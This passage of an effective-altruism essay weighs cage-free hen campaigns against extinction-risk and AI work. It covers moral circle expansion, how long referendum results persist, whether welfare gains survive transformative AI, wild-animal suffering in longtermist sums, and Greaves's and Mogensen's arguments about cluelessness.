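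There is some historical evidence that concern for one group leads to concern for others. Anthis and Paez point out that William Wilberforce, who campaigned against the slave trade, also helped found the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. But a few people with unusually wide sympathies may simply have joined both causes. More recent evidence is discouraging. About 87% of American adults agree that farmed animals feel pain roughly as humans do, yet around 99% of the country's farmed animals live on factory farms, and the share of vegetarians has stayed at 5% to 6% since 1999.

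### Objections to moral circle expansion

Anthis himself thinks the strongest objection is that technical research may be easier than changing society. Progress on values can also be undone, whereas an AI system that stays aligned only needs to be aligned once. He replies that lock-in might protect moral progress too, but it can do so only if the progress happens before the lock-in.

Anthis and Paez report two other doubts, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano raised in 2013. People's values may change anyway when they reflect, and groups that each promote their own values may largely cancel one another out. Anthis answers that hardly anyone is attached to having a small moral circle, and says he has never heard anyone express a wish to keep theirs small. That may be because people don't have to give anything up in a conversation. Livestock farmers would lose a good deal if the circle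 expanded, and they lobby to protect their interests.

Readers of the forum version, *Why I prioritize moral circle expansion*, questioned whether activists expand the moral circle at all. One suggested that the circle grows as societies become richer and people no longer gain from slavery or conquest. In that case, a donor who wants kinder values should perhaps fund whatever removes the incentive for cruelty. The British slave trade is a partial counterexample, because historians cited by Anthis and Paez found it was still highly profitable when Parliament outlawed it in 1807.

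Another reader argued that it may not matter much whether 10% or 100% of future people care about animals and digital minds. With advanced technology, the people who care could pay the others to treat these beings well, probably with little loss to either side. One reply was that support from 1% of people might achieve much less than support from 10%, especially for strange minds that few people recognise as sentient. Trade also works only for groups that still have some power when the bargaining starts.

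Another objection is that the work makes a difference only in a narrow set of cases. It matters only if the people who build advanced AI are open to arguments about whose suffering counts, are unlikely to reach the right conclusion on their own, and don't leave the question open for later reflection. If they do leave it open, better arguments can win later. One commenter therefore preferred to persuade AI developers to allow for reflection, which would also guard against other moral mistakes.

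*The hidden complexity of "moral circles"* also observes that the term "moral circle" has many meanings, and that some kinds of expansion could be far more important than others. This distinction matters a lot when judging campaigns for hens. Anthis doesn't expect farms with biological animals to last into the far future, because they are inefficient. He worries mainly about small or unfamiliar artificial minds. A cage-free campaign helps those minds only if people who object to cages go on, over several steps, to object to very different kinds of cruelty.

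### How long a close vote lasts

Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist at Stanford when he did the work, measured how long one kind of change lasts. As the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023) explains, he tracked more than 800 state policies that had been the subject of close referendums in the United States since 1900. (He was on the board of Animal Charity Evaluators in 2021, when he gave its staff a talk called *Longtermism in animal advocacy*.)

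Popular policies tend both to pass and to last, so counting surviving laws would exaggerate the effect of a vote. Freitas-Groff therefore used a regression discontinuity design, comparing measures that passed or failed by less than 2.5 percentage points. A measure that gets 50.5% of the vote is about as popular as one that gets 49.5%, so if the first is in force decades later and the second isn't, the result of the vote probably made the difference.

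A century later, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed. Passing therefore raised the chance that a policy was in force by about 40 percentage points. Many of the failed policies passed on a later attempt, mostly in the first few decades, and after that the gap barely narrowed. The pattern was similar across topics, across the political spectrum, and for both trivial and important policies.

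Charity analysts have usually assumed that winning a policy campaign puts the policy in force for about five extra years. Freitas-Groff estimated that the average was probably at least 100 years. One reader objected that analysts choose a short period partly to allow for other problems, such as a policy that remains in force after it has stopped mattering. Freitas-Groff partly agreed and thought 50 to 100 years might be reasonable, which is still 10 to 20 times the usual assumption.

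Freitas-Groff argues that laws last because people stop thinking about them. Interest peaks around the vote and then fades, and nobody bothers to repeal the law. That would help a ban on cages and a law on pandemic monitoring alike, but it counts against the idea that laws change values. He found no evidence that policies changed people's minds or built up their own support. He saw only slight signs that one measure led to a stronger version of itself, as when a ban on battery cages leads to a ban on roomier ones, and he didn't test whether it led to other laws for animals. He also guessed that company policies and culture don't last as well as laws, so his results are weak evidence about cage-free pledges.

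The effect falls to half its initial size in about 50 years, but only to 40% after 100, so the decline slows. Because the data cover only a century, the table starts from 40 points at year 100 and continues the decline at three possible rates.

| Share of the effect that survives each further century | Effect after 200 years | Effect after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, the same as in the first century | 16 points | 0.01 points |
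| 64%, the rate between years 50 and 100 | 26 points | 0.7 points |
| 90%, if the decline keeps slowing | 36 points | 15 points |

The estimates for 1,000 years differ by a factor of about 1,500, and we can't determine from the data which is closest. Only votes from before about 1923 are old enough to have a 100-year result. Every vote in the main sample also took place in a country that kept the same constitution throughout, and few countries have kept one for even two centuries.

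Durability alone wouldn't close the gap with extinction work. A cage ban that works for 1,000 years helps about ten times as many hens as one that works for 100, if the flock stays the same size. Extinction work leads the cage-free campaign by 10,000 to one if the time of perils is short and the risk afterwards is tiny. To compete in that case, the campaign has to affect something that grows, such as the number of beings that future people decide to protect.

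### Suspicious convergence

A donor who has funded hen campaigns for years might become convinced that the far future matters most, and then conclude that hen campaigns are also the best way to improve it. Gregory Lewis, a doctor who writes about effective altruism, calls this "suspicious convergence". His example is someone who supports the opera because it is best for the arts, then claims that it is also best for human welfare.

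Charities that do well by one standard often do fairly well by another, but the top charity is rarely the same. Similarly, the tennis players with the fastest serves do well, but they aren't the best players. If 100 charities had unrelated scores on two standards, there would be a 1% chance that the same one came first on both. A correlation between the scores would raise that chance, but with many charities it usually stays low. When a donor concludes that one charity is best by both standards, bias is often a likelier explanation than the conclusion being true, particularly if the donor already had a favourite.

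Lewis's test applies to the reasoning as well as the conclusion. He noticed that advocates tend to list some long-run benefits of animal work and point out that other work on the future is speculative, but rarely check whether those benefits are any less speculative or whether something else would spread good values better. He also asked why people so often recommend the same animal charities for the far future that they already recommended for helping animals now.

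Anthis is open to this charge. When a reader asked what to fund, he said that expanding the moral circle "ends up aligning fairly well" with ordinary effective animal advocacy. But he went on to list exceptions. He was more favourable to campaigns for legal rights and to general work against discrimination by species, neither of which looks very good from a near-term perspective, and less focused than before on wild animals. He also thought that anyone who expects digital minds to matter most should normally work on digital minds directly. Those are the kinds of changes that Lewis's argument would lead us to expect. (Lewis gave the Sentience Institute $1,000 on condition that Anthis publish the 2018 essay, without necessarily agreeing with it.)

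The warning shows that animal work is unlikely to be the best option for the far future by coincidence, not that it is bad for the far future. Lewis admits he used to make the same argument for charities that fight poverty. A donor can avoid the problem by claiming less, for example that hen campaigns are the best way to help animals now and have some long-run benefits. That claim is much more plausible, but it gives no reason to rank the campaigns above work to prevent extinction if the ranking depends on long-run effects.

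### Near-term good with lasting ripples

The philosopher Richard Chappell starts from the longtermist premise that almost all expected value lies in the far future, but reaches a more favourable view of ordinary charity. He suggests that donors could ignore near-term benefits as such and look for actions whose effects are likely to keep spreading. He thinks global health does well by this standard, because a healthy person in a reasonably functional society usually benefits others, and some of those benefits, such as economic growth, can compound. Animals "aren't going to pay it forward", he argues, so a donor who wants effects that spread reliably should prefer global health to animal welfare.

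This is close to the 2014 argument, but Chappell adds a distinction that changes the conclusion for some donors. The option most likely to improve the future may not have the highest expected value, because an unlikely success can be enormous. Animal work might change human conscience enough to prevent a future in which people cause suffering on an industrial scale. He considers this unlikely, and assumes that most extra money for animals only hastens changes that would happen anyway. But if transformative AI is near and locks in people's values, making those changes a few years sooner could have a permanent effect.

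He ends up with three strategies that each deserve some weight:

- A donor who simply wants to reduce suffering should choose animal welfare.
- A donor who wants reliable growth in humanity's capacities should choose global health.
- A donor who accepts long shots should probably choose work on existential risk, but might reasonably rank animal welfare above ordinary global health.

Chappell also suggested that Open Philanthropy should think of its global health grants as a cautious way of improving the long run, rather than as a budget for people who don't care about it. That would explain why a funder might pass over hens even if it accepted the near-term estimates in their favour.

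The weak part of this proposal is the word "reliable". Bednets reliably save children, but it is much less certain that saving children makes the world better in 500 years. Tomasik's doubt about growth applies here, since a richer world may also develop dangerous technology sooner. Lewis's test applies too, because a charity chosen for saving lives cheaply is unlikely to be the one with the best long-run effects. Chappell himself says that a global health programme would probably need to find and support exceptionally talented people to match the transformative potential of animal work.

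### Whether today's gains would survive AI

AI may affect farmed animals well before it transforms anything else. Lewis Bollard, who led Open Philanthropy's work on farmed animals, noted in *What could AI mean for animals?* that one Microsoft system had helped a shrimp producer raise output per acre by 50%, presumably by crowding the shrimp closer together. The meat industry has adopted technologies that raise output quickly and mostly ignored those that improve welfare. The *Animal Welfare and Policy Risk Index (AWPRI)* (2026) adds that automated monitoring could speed up intensive farming most where welfare laws are weak. There, AI could erode recent gains in animal welfare without any change in the law.

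A larger transformation might make cages and pledges irrelevant. In *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, Lizka and West (2025) expect that by about 2035 little about the world will be as it is today. They see no reason to think that McDonald's would keep a promise about eggs in an economy where human labour had lost its value, or that McDonald's, eggs or cages would still exist. They advise counting only the benefits that arrive before the transformation, unless advocates have a specific reason to expect more. They spent two or three days on the review and hold its conclusions loosely.

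One estimate of a Polish charity's work assumed a median of 37 years before a company's commitment stopped being relevant. Lizka and West's rough adjustment for AI cut this to nine. As a simple rule, they also suggest assuming a 10% chance each year that the work becomes obsolete. Under that rule, a law that would otherwise have made a difference for 100 years is worth at most ten years of benefits.

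The rule reduces the near-term value of hen campaigns much less. Rethink Priorities in effect credited each campaign with roughly 6 to 15 years of flocks. If those years start now, the 10% rule reduces them to between 4.7 and 7.9, a cut of 22% to 47%. Rethink Priorities' fund uses a 40% discount for AI. The rule therefore removes less than half of a campaign's value for a donor who values it for the hens it helps this decade, but nearly all of it for one who hoped the pledges themselves would last for centuries.

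Bollard thought it too harsh to count later effects as zero. In a comment on the review, he described six ways the world might look in 2050. In three of them the pledge no longer matters, because there are no physical humans, people eat completely different food, or nobody wants McDonald's. In the other three, McDonald's survives radical change, AI turns out to be more like the internet, or AI as capable as humans never arrives. He saw no reason to call the last three much less likely than the first three. West replied that a 40% rise in egg prices already makes companies feel justified in dropping their pledges, so a company run by robots in a new world order would have an even better excuse. He also expected companies in such a world to find something more profitable, and possibly crueller, than battery cages.

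Both points can be right. With a constant 10% annual risk of obsolescence, the chance that a narrowly won law still makes a difference after a century is about one in 100,000. But using Freitas-Groff's results, a donor who sees even a 20% chance that AI never transforms the future should put the law's chance at about 8%. AI's progress since the review has made Bollard's last two scenarios less likely, but far from impossible.

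Others disagree about whether farming itself would survive. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* puts the chance that AI ends factory farming at 32%, assuming humans as we know them continue to exist. The estimate multiplies an 80% chance that cultivated meat becomes possible by a 40% chance that it then makes up most meat production. Adelstein had suggested 80% and 70%, which gives 56%. The 40% figure is based on the view that AI would make ordinary meat very cheap too, so people would eat whichever they liked better, and only 13% of consumers say they would prefer cultivated meat. But richer societies could easily afford better conditions for animals.

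Dickens, who made the earlier model, rejects this picture in *The future will be weirder than that*. He thinks AI progress will either slow down or lead to superintelligence, and that in no plausible future does AI transform the world while factory farming continues. A superintelligence would be better than people at campaigning and policy, so the skills and institutions that advocates build now may be of little use. He objects to plans that expect AI to revolutionise food technology but leave food regulation unchanged, though not to ordinary animal advocacy as a bet on slower AI progress.

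Some work for animals now targets the transformation directly. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes training language models to associate a helpful and honest assistant with compassion for animals. The compassion carried over to humans and to unfamiliar kinds of beings, although neither had appeared in the training data. Anthis hopes for the same spillover in people, where it is harder to test. It is less clear whether the effect would last. Lizka and West doubt that today's training methods will shape much more powerful systems. They also worry that crude pro-animal values could backfire, for example if an AI kept farms running in a "humane" form when people would otherwise have abandoned them.

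They are more hopeful about preventing bad lock-ins, though they knew of no project ready for large donations. Their example is the rule that makes the US Department of Agriculture buy surplus farm products, which could keep animal farming profitable even if nobody wanted the meat. They expect parts of American law to be unusually likely to survive a transformation. Freitas-Groff's finding that people forget to repeal things is consistent with this.

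Dickens goes further and suspects, though not very confidently, that the best thing animal advocates can do is campaign for a pause in AI development. Many longtermist donors already fund efforts to slow or control AI because they fear extinction. An animal advocate who took Dickens's advice would fund much the same organisations, but for the sake of animals.

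## Animals in the long-term future

The estimates so far of the value of preventing extinction have counted only people. If 10 billion people survive another year, that counts as 10 billion good years, whatever happens to animals. Christian Tarsney also left animals out of his model. He thought it very unclear whether longtermist projects help or harm them, and guessed that including them would change his results by a factor of 100 at most. Browning and Veit disagree with him on both points in *Longtermism and Animals*, a chapter of the 2025 collection *Essays on Longtermism*.

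### A hundred thousand animals for each person

The philosophers Heather Browning and Walter Veit argue that if the future matters because so many people may live in it, it should matter at least as much because of the animals. They put the number of vertebrates at about 10^11 on land and 10^15 in the sea, compared with 10^10 people, or roughly 100,000 vertebrates per person. Every year, farmers raise and kill some 70 billion chickens and 90 billion fish.

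With 100,000 of these vertebrates for every person, people outweigh the animals in total only if the average animal has less than 1/100,000 of a person's moral weight. A fish may count for much less than a person, but probably not that much less. Even weighting by neuron count gives a hen 1/389 of a person's weight. Most of these vertebrates are fish with smaller brains than a hen's, so their average weight would be lower, but still well above 1/100,000.

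Browning and Veit next argue that many of these lives are bad. By their figures, almost three quarters of land vertebrates live on farms, where many broiler chickens go lame because breeders select them for fast growth and many sows can't turn around in their stalls. They conclude that animals deserve far more weight in longtermist decisions, and that in some cases the interests of animals may outweigh those of people.

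They even suspect that short-term help for animals could be worth more than long-term work for human societies. Their example is that a low estimate of the number of people still to come, 10^15, equals the number of vertebrates in the sea today. The comparison is loose, because they don't calculate the expected value of either kind of work, and no charity can reach a quadrillion fish.

Gary O'Brien (2024), a philosopher at Lingnan University, argues for much the same view in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*. He breaks the usual case for longtermism into four premises: suffering is equally bad whenever it happens, the future may be enormous, we should help others when doing so doesn't demand too much of us, and some actions we can take now could change the far future. He sees no reason why any of these premises should apply to people but not to animals.

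The premise about the number of future animals is the easiest to doubt, since wild populations are shrinking. O'Brien answers that longtermists work with expected numbers. A 50% chance that no people will live in the far future only halves the expected number of people, and the same goes for animals. Humans are also one species among millions, so it would be surprising if we outlasted all the others.

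### Are most wild lives bad?

O'Brien assumes that most wild animals experience more suffering than enjoyment. Many species produce huge numbers of young, and in a stable population only about two from each pair live to replace their parents. The rest starve, die of disease or get eaten, often within days. Because natural selection produces this pattern, O'Brien expects it to last as long as sentient animals do, perhaps another billion years.

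He then makes a deliberately low estimate of the suffering. If 10 trillion animals die each year after one minute of net suffering each, the total is about 19 million years of suffering annually (O'Brien gives 18.2 million). With a quadrillion deaths, the total is 100 times higher.

A reader of the paper objected that we learn little about an animal's life from the minute it spends dying. Toby Ord, whose estimates of existential risk appeared earlier, replied that he wasn't convinced that suffering makes the natural world bad on balance. Browning and Veit, who agree with O'Brien on much else, also doubt that suffering outweighs good experience in the wild. O'Brien's argument also depends on whether newly hatched animals can feel, since they make up a great many of the deaths. He assumes that all vertebrates can. He gives good reason to think that most wild lives are short, but a fish larva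 that dies in seconds may have felt very little.

O'Brien's figures also show how much his case depends on duration. He estimates that animals raised for food endure 16 billion years of suffering every year, almost 900 times his low estimate for wild animals and nearly nine times his high one. He still gives wild animals priority, partly because he expects their suffering to continue long after farming might have ended.

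### When preventing extinction does harm

Farmed birds would mostly disappear if humanity did, and without us no animals would reach other planets. A donor who counts animals should therefore include both groups in the value of human survival:

value of a year of survival = people × quality of their lives + animals that exist only because we survive × moral weight × quality of their lives

Quality is 1 for a year in full health, 0 for a year no better than not existing, and negative for anything worse. The table assumes 10 billion people at a quality of 1, and animals at either −0.5 or 0.5. The moral weights are 1/3 for a farmed bird and 0.03 for a small wild animal, close to Rethink Priorities' medians for a chicken and a shrimp. Results are in DALYs per dollar, using Adelstein's price and a constant extinction risk of 0.1% per year, so the first row repeats the earlier figure for people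 alone.

| Animals that a surviving civilisation adds | If their lives are bad | If their lives are good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 30 billion farmed birds | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 60 billion farmed birds | 0 | 0.2 |
| 300 billion farmed birds | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 10 trillion small wild animals on another planet | −1.4 | 1.6 |

Six badly treated birds per person are enough to cancel the whole benefit of human survival. Today's world is probably closer to the second row than the third, because most of the 70 billion chickens killed each year live only a few weeks, so far fewer are alive at any one time. In the last row, work to prevent extinction either does twice as much good per dollar as the cage-free campaign, which averts 0.8 DALYs per dollar, or does nearly twice as much harm as the campaign does good.

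In the most favourable case considered earlier, a short time of perils made work to prevent extinction 80,000 times more valuable, but if the ratio of animals to people stays the same, it multiplies the negative figures by 80,000 too. So the donors who are most impressed by the size of the future have the most reason to worry about whether its value is positive or negative.

The bad case in the last row is much worse than O'Brien's low estimate because it treats the animals' whole lives as bad. If each animal instead has one minute of net suffering, and a year of such suffering counts as 100 DALYs before applying the moral weight, the extra planet reduces the value of survival by less than 1%. With a quadrillion deaths a year, the reduction is more than half.

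Earth's wild animals will be here whether or not we are. If their lives are bad, human extinction would remove the only species that might one day improve them, and may also give them more land on which to multiply. O'Brien therefore supports work to prevent human extinction. Ord makes the similar but broader argument that people matter most as the only moral agents we know of, because without them nobody would be trying to make the future good or just.

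On the table's assumptions, raising the welfare of 10 trillion small wild animals from −0.5 to 0 would add 1.5 DALYs per dollar, and populating one other planet with such animals would subtract the same amount. A donor who thinks life in the wild is very bad therefore can't judge whether human survival is good without also guessing whether our descendants will repair ecosystems or spread them.

### Survival against improvement

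Longtermists can try to make survival likelier, or they can try to make the future better if we survive. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the second aim deserves about as much priority as the first. The essays rely on a simple model:

value of the future = S × F

S is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, and F is the expected value of the future if it does, as a share of the best we could feasibly achieve. MacAskill suggests 80% for S and 10% for F, which makes the expected value of the future 8% of the best feasible. Removing all risk of a near-total loss would raise this to 10%, a gain of two points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large.

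Nobody can raise either F or S to its maximum, so it is more useful for a donor to compare the gain from one percentage point of each. One point of F adds 0.8 points of value, and one point of S adds 0.1. Work on survival is therefore better only if a dollar raises S by more than eight times as many points as it would raise F. That might well be the case, and MacAskill thinks the difficulty of finding work that reliably raises F is the strongest argument against his view.

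Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) adds a reason to discount survival work, because a world that needs saving is probably in poor shape. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. If a donor's grant prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world was badly run. The expected F then falls from 10% to 1.9%, so preventing the catastrophe was about a fifth as valuable as it first appeared. Forethought discounts survival work further because it thinks that if only humans died out, another species on Earth would more likely than not develop a civilisation eventually.

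All this assumes that F is positive, as Forethought acknowledges. Farmed or wild animals could make it negative. If F is −10%, each extra point of S makes the future 0.1 points worse, while each extra point of F still makes it 0.8 points better. Counting animals therefore weakens the case for survival work much more than the case for improvement. But MacAskill focuses on making good futures better rather than on avoiding futures that are bad overall, and he counts only human lives when he illustrates how good a continuation of today's world would be. A donor who worries about animals can use his formula but would need a different estimate of F.

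Effective altruists had already debated the same choice from 17 to 23 March 2025, during the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*. They voted, on a scale from full disagreement to full agreement, on whether reducing the chance of "our extinction" is better at the margin than increasing the value of futures in which we survive. The organiser's round-up, *Best of*, shows the final vote as a picture. Even a lopsided vote would be hard to interpret, because people understood the question differently.

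The organisers had defined "our" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, including digital minds. An AI killing everyone and carrying on without us would therefore count as survival. MacAskill pointed out that most work on AI safety would then belong under improving the future. In the week's *Discussion thread*, Owen Cotton-Barratt voted for improvement partly for this reason. Another participant ignored the definition because he found it too far from ordinary usage.

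The comments are more informative than the vote. Several people who favoured preventing extinction agreed that improving the future might matter more, but doubted that anyone knew how to do it. One added that people with almost any moral view should want to avoid extinction, whereas people a century ago would have chosen a future that seems bad to us now. On the other side, some participants thought the future might be bad overall, often because of animals or digital minds. Michael St. Jules, who sees no value in creating future beings for their own sake, preferred improving the future because far more beings will have their welfare at stake if we survive than would die in an extinction.

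One participant thought the far future was bad on average and that reducing extinction risk only made more of it. Asked why he didn't try to raise the risk, he said this would mean breaking good rules, such as those against lying and killing. St. Jules suggested that someone with this view could still try to persuade others to stop funding work to reduce extinction risk. Another reply was that people might turn a bad future into a good one, which is again a reason to work on improving the future.

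Adelstein, whose figures for extinction work appeared earlier, has since moved towards improving the future. In *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), published under his pen name, he says MacAskill's essays dramatically changed his mind about the best thing to do. He now works at Forethought.

None of this guarantees that a future better for people will be better for animals. The EA Forum held another vote on that question in March 2026, during its *AGI & Animals Debate Week*. The statement was that if artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) goes well for humans, "it'll go well for animals". A participant in *AGI & Animals* (2026) saw a slight majority against the statement and much uncertainty. Another, Tristan Katz, argued that the answer should depend on how wild animals fare, because most animals are wild. By that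 standard, a future without farms might still not go well for animals.

### Work for animals not yet born

Some of the proposals would be familiar to any animal charity. Browning and Veit want to end factory farming, for instance through cultivated meat or by removing the subsidies that make intensive farming profitable. They also suggest influencing the rules for fish farming while the industry is young, and think changing human values is the most likely way to have a lasting effect. O'Brien likewise recommends promoting concern for animals and teaching people about suffering in the wild. All three want concern for animals to spread before values lock in, which for O'Brien means before settlers take livestock into space.

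Other proposals have little in common with a cage-free campaign. O'Brien wants an international body to stop people from carrying nonhuman life to other planets and require them to decontaminate spacecraft. He also wants research into helping wild animals on a large scale, perhaps with gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a population by making almost all offspring inherit it. A gene drive needs little further work once released, but it would be hard to recall. Browning and Veit, who also mention gene drives, warn that people have been terrible at changing ecosystems without causing further harm.

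They also consider creating more animals with good lives. They write that if dogs can feel as much pleasure as people and need less to be happy, that is a reason to want more dogs, perhaps even at the expense of some future people. They suggest breeding or engineering animals to enjoy life more. A donor who cares only about reducing suffering would have no reason to fund extra happy dogs, but might fund engineering that made existing animals suffer less.

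A cage-free campaign helps a hen within a few years, and an auditor can check that she has left her cage. O'Brien illustrates what a space rule might achieve by imagining one other planet where, for a billion years, wild animals suffer as much as in his low estimate for Earth. Reducing the chance of this by 0.1 percentage points would prevent 18.2 trillion years of suffering in expectation, as much as ending the suffering of all animals raised for food on Earth for more than 1,100 years.

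This depends almost entirely on how long the rule lasts. If it lasts a thousand years and somebody then populates the planet, it prevents a thousand years of animal suffering instead of a billion, and the same 0.1 points is worth about as much as ending the suffering in animal farming for ten hours. O'Brien gives no cost for the rule and says researchers would need to estimate one.

The case for decontaminating spacecraft is weaker still. O'Brien fears that microbes from Earth could evolve into sentient animals elsewhere. He dates life on Earth to about four billion years ago and sentient animals to about half a billion years ago, so the process took about 3.5 billion years here. If people survive, they will have plenty of time to intervene. Settlers could create the problem much sooner by deliberately releasing animals.

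### If farms end or other minds take over

Future societies may not stop farming animals without help from longtermists. Browning and Veit say that the number of intensively farmed animals is still rising, even as more people become vegan. O'Brien thinks people might keep farms after cheap substitutes arrive because they want "authentic" meat, and that they might also find new uses for animals, such as growing organs for transplant.

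These are good reasons to think that animal farming might not end, but they don't show that it will last for thousands of years. If it would end soon even without campaigns against it, those campaigns do little for the far future. A donor could still go by the expected number of farmed animals, in which case a 1% chance of 100 times today's number counts as much as a certainty of today's number. The result then depends on small chances of enormous populations, as the case for human survival does.

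Settlers might also leave animals behind. Browning and Veit concede that there is no simple reply to this. New settlements might raise livestock for protein, or people might build ecosystems on other planets. But O'Brien himself notes that taking farm animals along would be costly and difficult. If people spread across many planets without animals, Earth's animals would become a small part of the total.

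Digital minds could outnumber both groups, but O'Brien replies that some of them might be animals. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, so if the computing power needed to run a digital mind is proportional to its number of neurons, a computer that can run one person can run about 1,200 mice. Whether the mice are a better use of the computer depends on the exponent that relates neurons to moral weight. At Grilo's preferred value of 0.5, the mice together count for about 35 people. At 1 they count for one person, and above 1 they count for less.

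Digital minds wouldn't necessarily make F positive either. One participant in the *Existential Choices* week warned that the future could be very bad if people treat digital minds as they now treat livestock. Browning and Veit think neglecting animals now makes this more likely.

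## When the total effects cannot be known

Even an estimate that counts people, hens and wild animals leaves out most of what a donation does. A cage-free campaign changes what farmers plant, what companies charge for eggs and which people meet, and those changes cause further changes for centuries. Philosophers call donors clueless when they have no non-arbitrary grounds for saying whether an action's total effects are good or bad. Cluelessness is a worse problem than a disputed moral weight, because a clueless donor can't even say that giving the money is better than keeping it.

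### Simple and complex cluelessness

The philosopher Hilary Greaves begins *Cluelessness* with someone who helps an old lady across the road. Both then arrive everywhere a little later and slightly delay other people. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds almost certainly means a different child. Everything that child goes on to do is an effect of helping the old lady, and probably matters more than her getting across the road.

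These effects don't reliably cancel out. If 10,000 independent effects each make the world one unit better or worse at random, the total will be about 80 units from zero on average, and that average distance grows with the number of effects.

Greaves still thinks this simple cluelessness is harmless. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. So the two stories cancel out in the expected value, even though the actual effects don't.

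Greaves's answer relies on the principle of indifference, under which we treat possibilities as equally likely if we have no more reason to believe one than another. The philosopher James Lenman rejects the principle, and many others agree with him because it can lead to contradictory probabilities. If we know nothing about the colour of a book, we might give "red" a probability of one half, because the book is either red or not, or one tenth, because we have listed ten possible colours. Greaves replies that this refutes only the fully general principle, since we would all still give a coin we know nothing about an even chance of landing heads.

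Both causes have many of these harmless unknowns. A petition about cages might keep a supermarket buyer at work late, and an AI safety grant might lead a researcher to move to another city and marry someone else. Neither possibility gives a donor a reason to rank the causes differently.

Complex cluelessness is more troubling. It arises when three conditions hold:

1. We have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of one option would tend to be substantially better.
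2. We have some reasons to think the same of the other option.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Greaves uses the example of malaria nets. Saving children affects the size of the population, but researchers disagree about how much birth rates fall in response, and people disagree about whether the world has too many people or too few. The arguments on each side aren't symmetrical, so the principle of indifference doesn't apply.

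A cage-free campaign seems to meet the same conditions, since it might set a precedent or make people complacent about eating eggs. So does an AI safety grant, which might help prevent a catastrophe or might produce techniques that let companies release more powerful systems sooner.

Greaves isn't sure how serious the problem is. Choosing a job, having children and giving up caffeine can all meet the three conditions, yet most people decide without much distress, and perhaps donors should too. But someone choosing a job mostly cares about effects on their own life, which they will live to see, while a donor will never learn how their grant affected the year 3000.

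### Mogensen's argument

Another philosopher, Andreas Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, argues that complex cluelessness undermines the rankings of charities that effective altruists usually accept. His argument has five steps:

1. Differences in expected value between options come almost entirely from the long run.
2. Our evidence about the long run is too thin and mixed to support exact probabilities. A reasonable donor therefore has a whole set of probability assignments, each compatible with the evidence.
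3. The maximality rule applies. Under this rule, a donor should prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value on every assignment in the set. Any option is permissible unless some alternative beats it on all of them.
4. On at least one reasonable assignment, the charity that effective altruists rank lower has the higher expected value.
5. A donor who cares only about doing the most good therefore needn't prefer the charity they rank higher.

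Mogensen compares malaria nets with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on average to give a seriously ill child a special experience, such as being Batman's sidekick for a day. Saving a child's life with nets costs less. But if saving lives raises the risk of human extinction even very slightly on some reasonable assignment of probabilities, that added risk can outweigh the lives saved, so the donor may choose either charity. This doesn't make the charities equally good. If they were, a small extra benefit from one would make it better, but here the donor would still be unable to rank them.

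The next table applies the rule to a cage-free campaign and an AI safety grant. Its four assignments are illustrations based on the earlier estimates, in DALYs per dollar. They use Adelstein's figure for extinction work as the value of the grant.

| What the assignment assumes | Campaign | AI grant |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk stays at 0.1% a year, and the grant lowers it | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| The time of perils ends after two centuries and leaves a risk of one in a million per century, and the grant lowers the present risk | 0.8 | 8,000 |
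| The same, but the grant raises the present risk by as much as it was meant to lower it | 0.8 | −8,000 |
| As in the second row, but the campaign also raises the present risk, by a thousandth of the amount the grant lowers it | −7.2 | 8,000 |

If all four assignments are reasonable, neither option does better than the other, or than keeping the money, in every row. The fourth row requires each dollar to raise the probability of extinction by only 10^-17. No study could rule out an increase that small, even though the row may look contrived.

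A donor who insists on exact probabilities will get an unreliable answer. If the second and third rows are the only possibilities, a grant with a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of backfiring has an expected benefit of 160 DALYs per dollar, 200 times that of the campaign. If the percentages are reversed, the grant has an expected harm of 160 DALYs per dollar. Nobody has evidence that can distinguish 51% from 49% in this case, which is a good reason to accept Mogensen's second step.

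Switching to work aimed directly at the far future may not help. Mogensen points out that the results of such work unfold over periods far too long to observe, so donors must rely on intuitive guesses, which have a poor record where people can check them. He says the question needs more study, but doubts that the maximality rule would require anyone to choose this work.

The fourth step is the hardest to establish. Mogensen admits he can't prove that a reasonable donor's set must be so wide, because philosophers have no accepted account of which assignments belong in it. He relies instead on the intuition that our evidence is very ambiguous, and he thinks anyone who denies this has the burden of proof.

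The maximality rule also has a known flaw, which the philosopher Adam Elga illustrated with two bets. Suppose one bet wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't, and the other wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit. But if someone's probabilities for rain range from below 40% to above 60%, the rule permits them to turn down each bet in turn and miss the guaranteed profit.

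One alternative is to judge each option by its worst assignment. In the table, this would put the campaign ahead of the grant, but keeping the money would beat both. Mogensen thinks rationality surely can't require so much pessimism. He claims only that we can't rule out maximality. He is inclined to believe the usual rankings, but he knows of no decision theory that supports them without understating how uncertain we are.

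### Bracketing

Most people would probably choose the nets over the Batman wish anyway, and ignore the consequences nobody can foresee. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) try to turn that reaction into a theory. They simplify Mogensen's case to three beneficiaries: a child whom nets would save, a child who would get a wish, and future generations. Saving the first child is worth 10 and granting the wish is worth 1. The future is worth −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't.

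If the donor funds the wish, resources have a 30% chance of running out and the total expected value is 6. If the donor funds nets, that chance could be anywhere from 30% to 80%, and the total expected value from 15 down to −60. Neither option is better at every probability in that range. If we set aside, or "bracket", the future generations, the nets are better, with an expected value of 10 compared with 1 for the wish.

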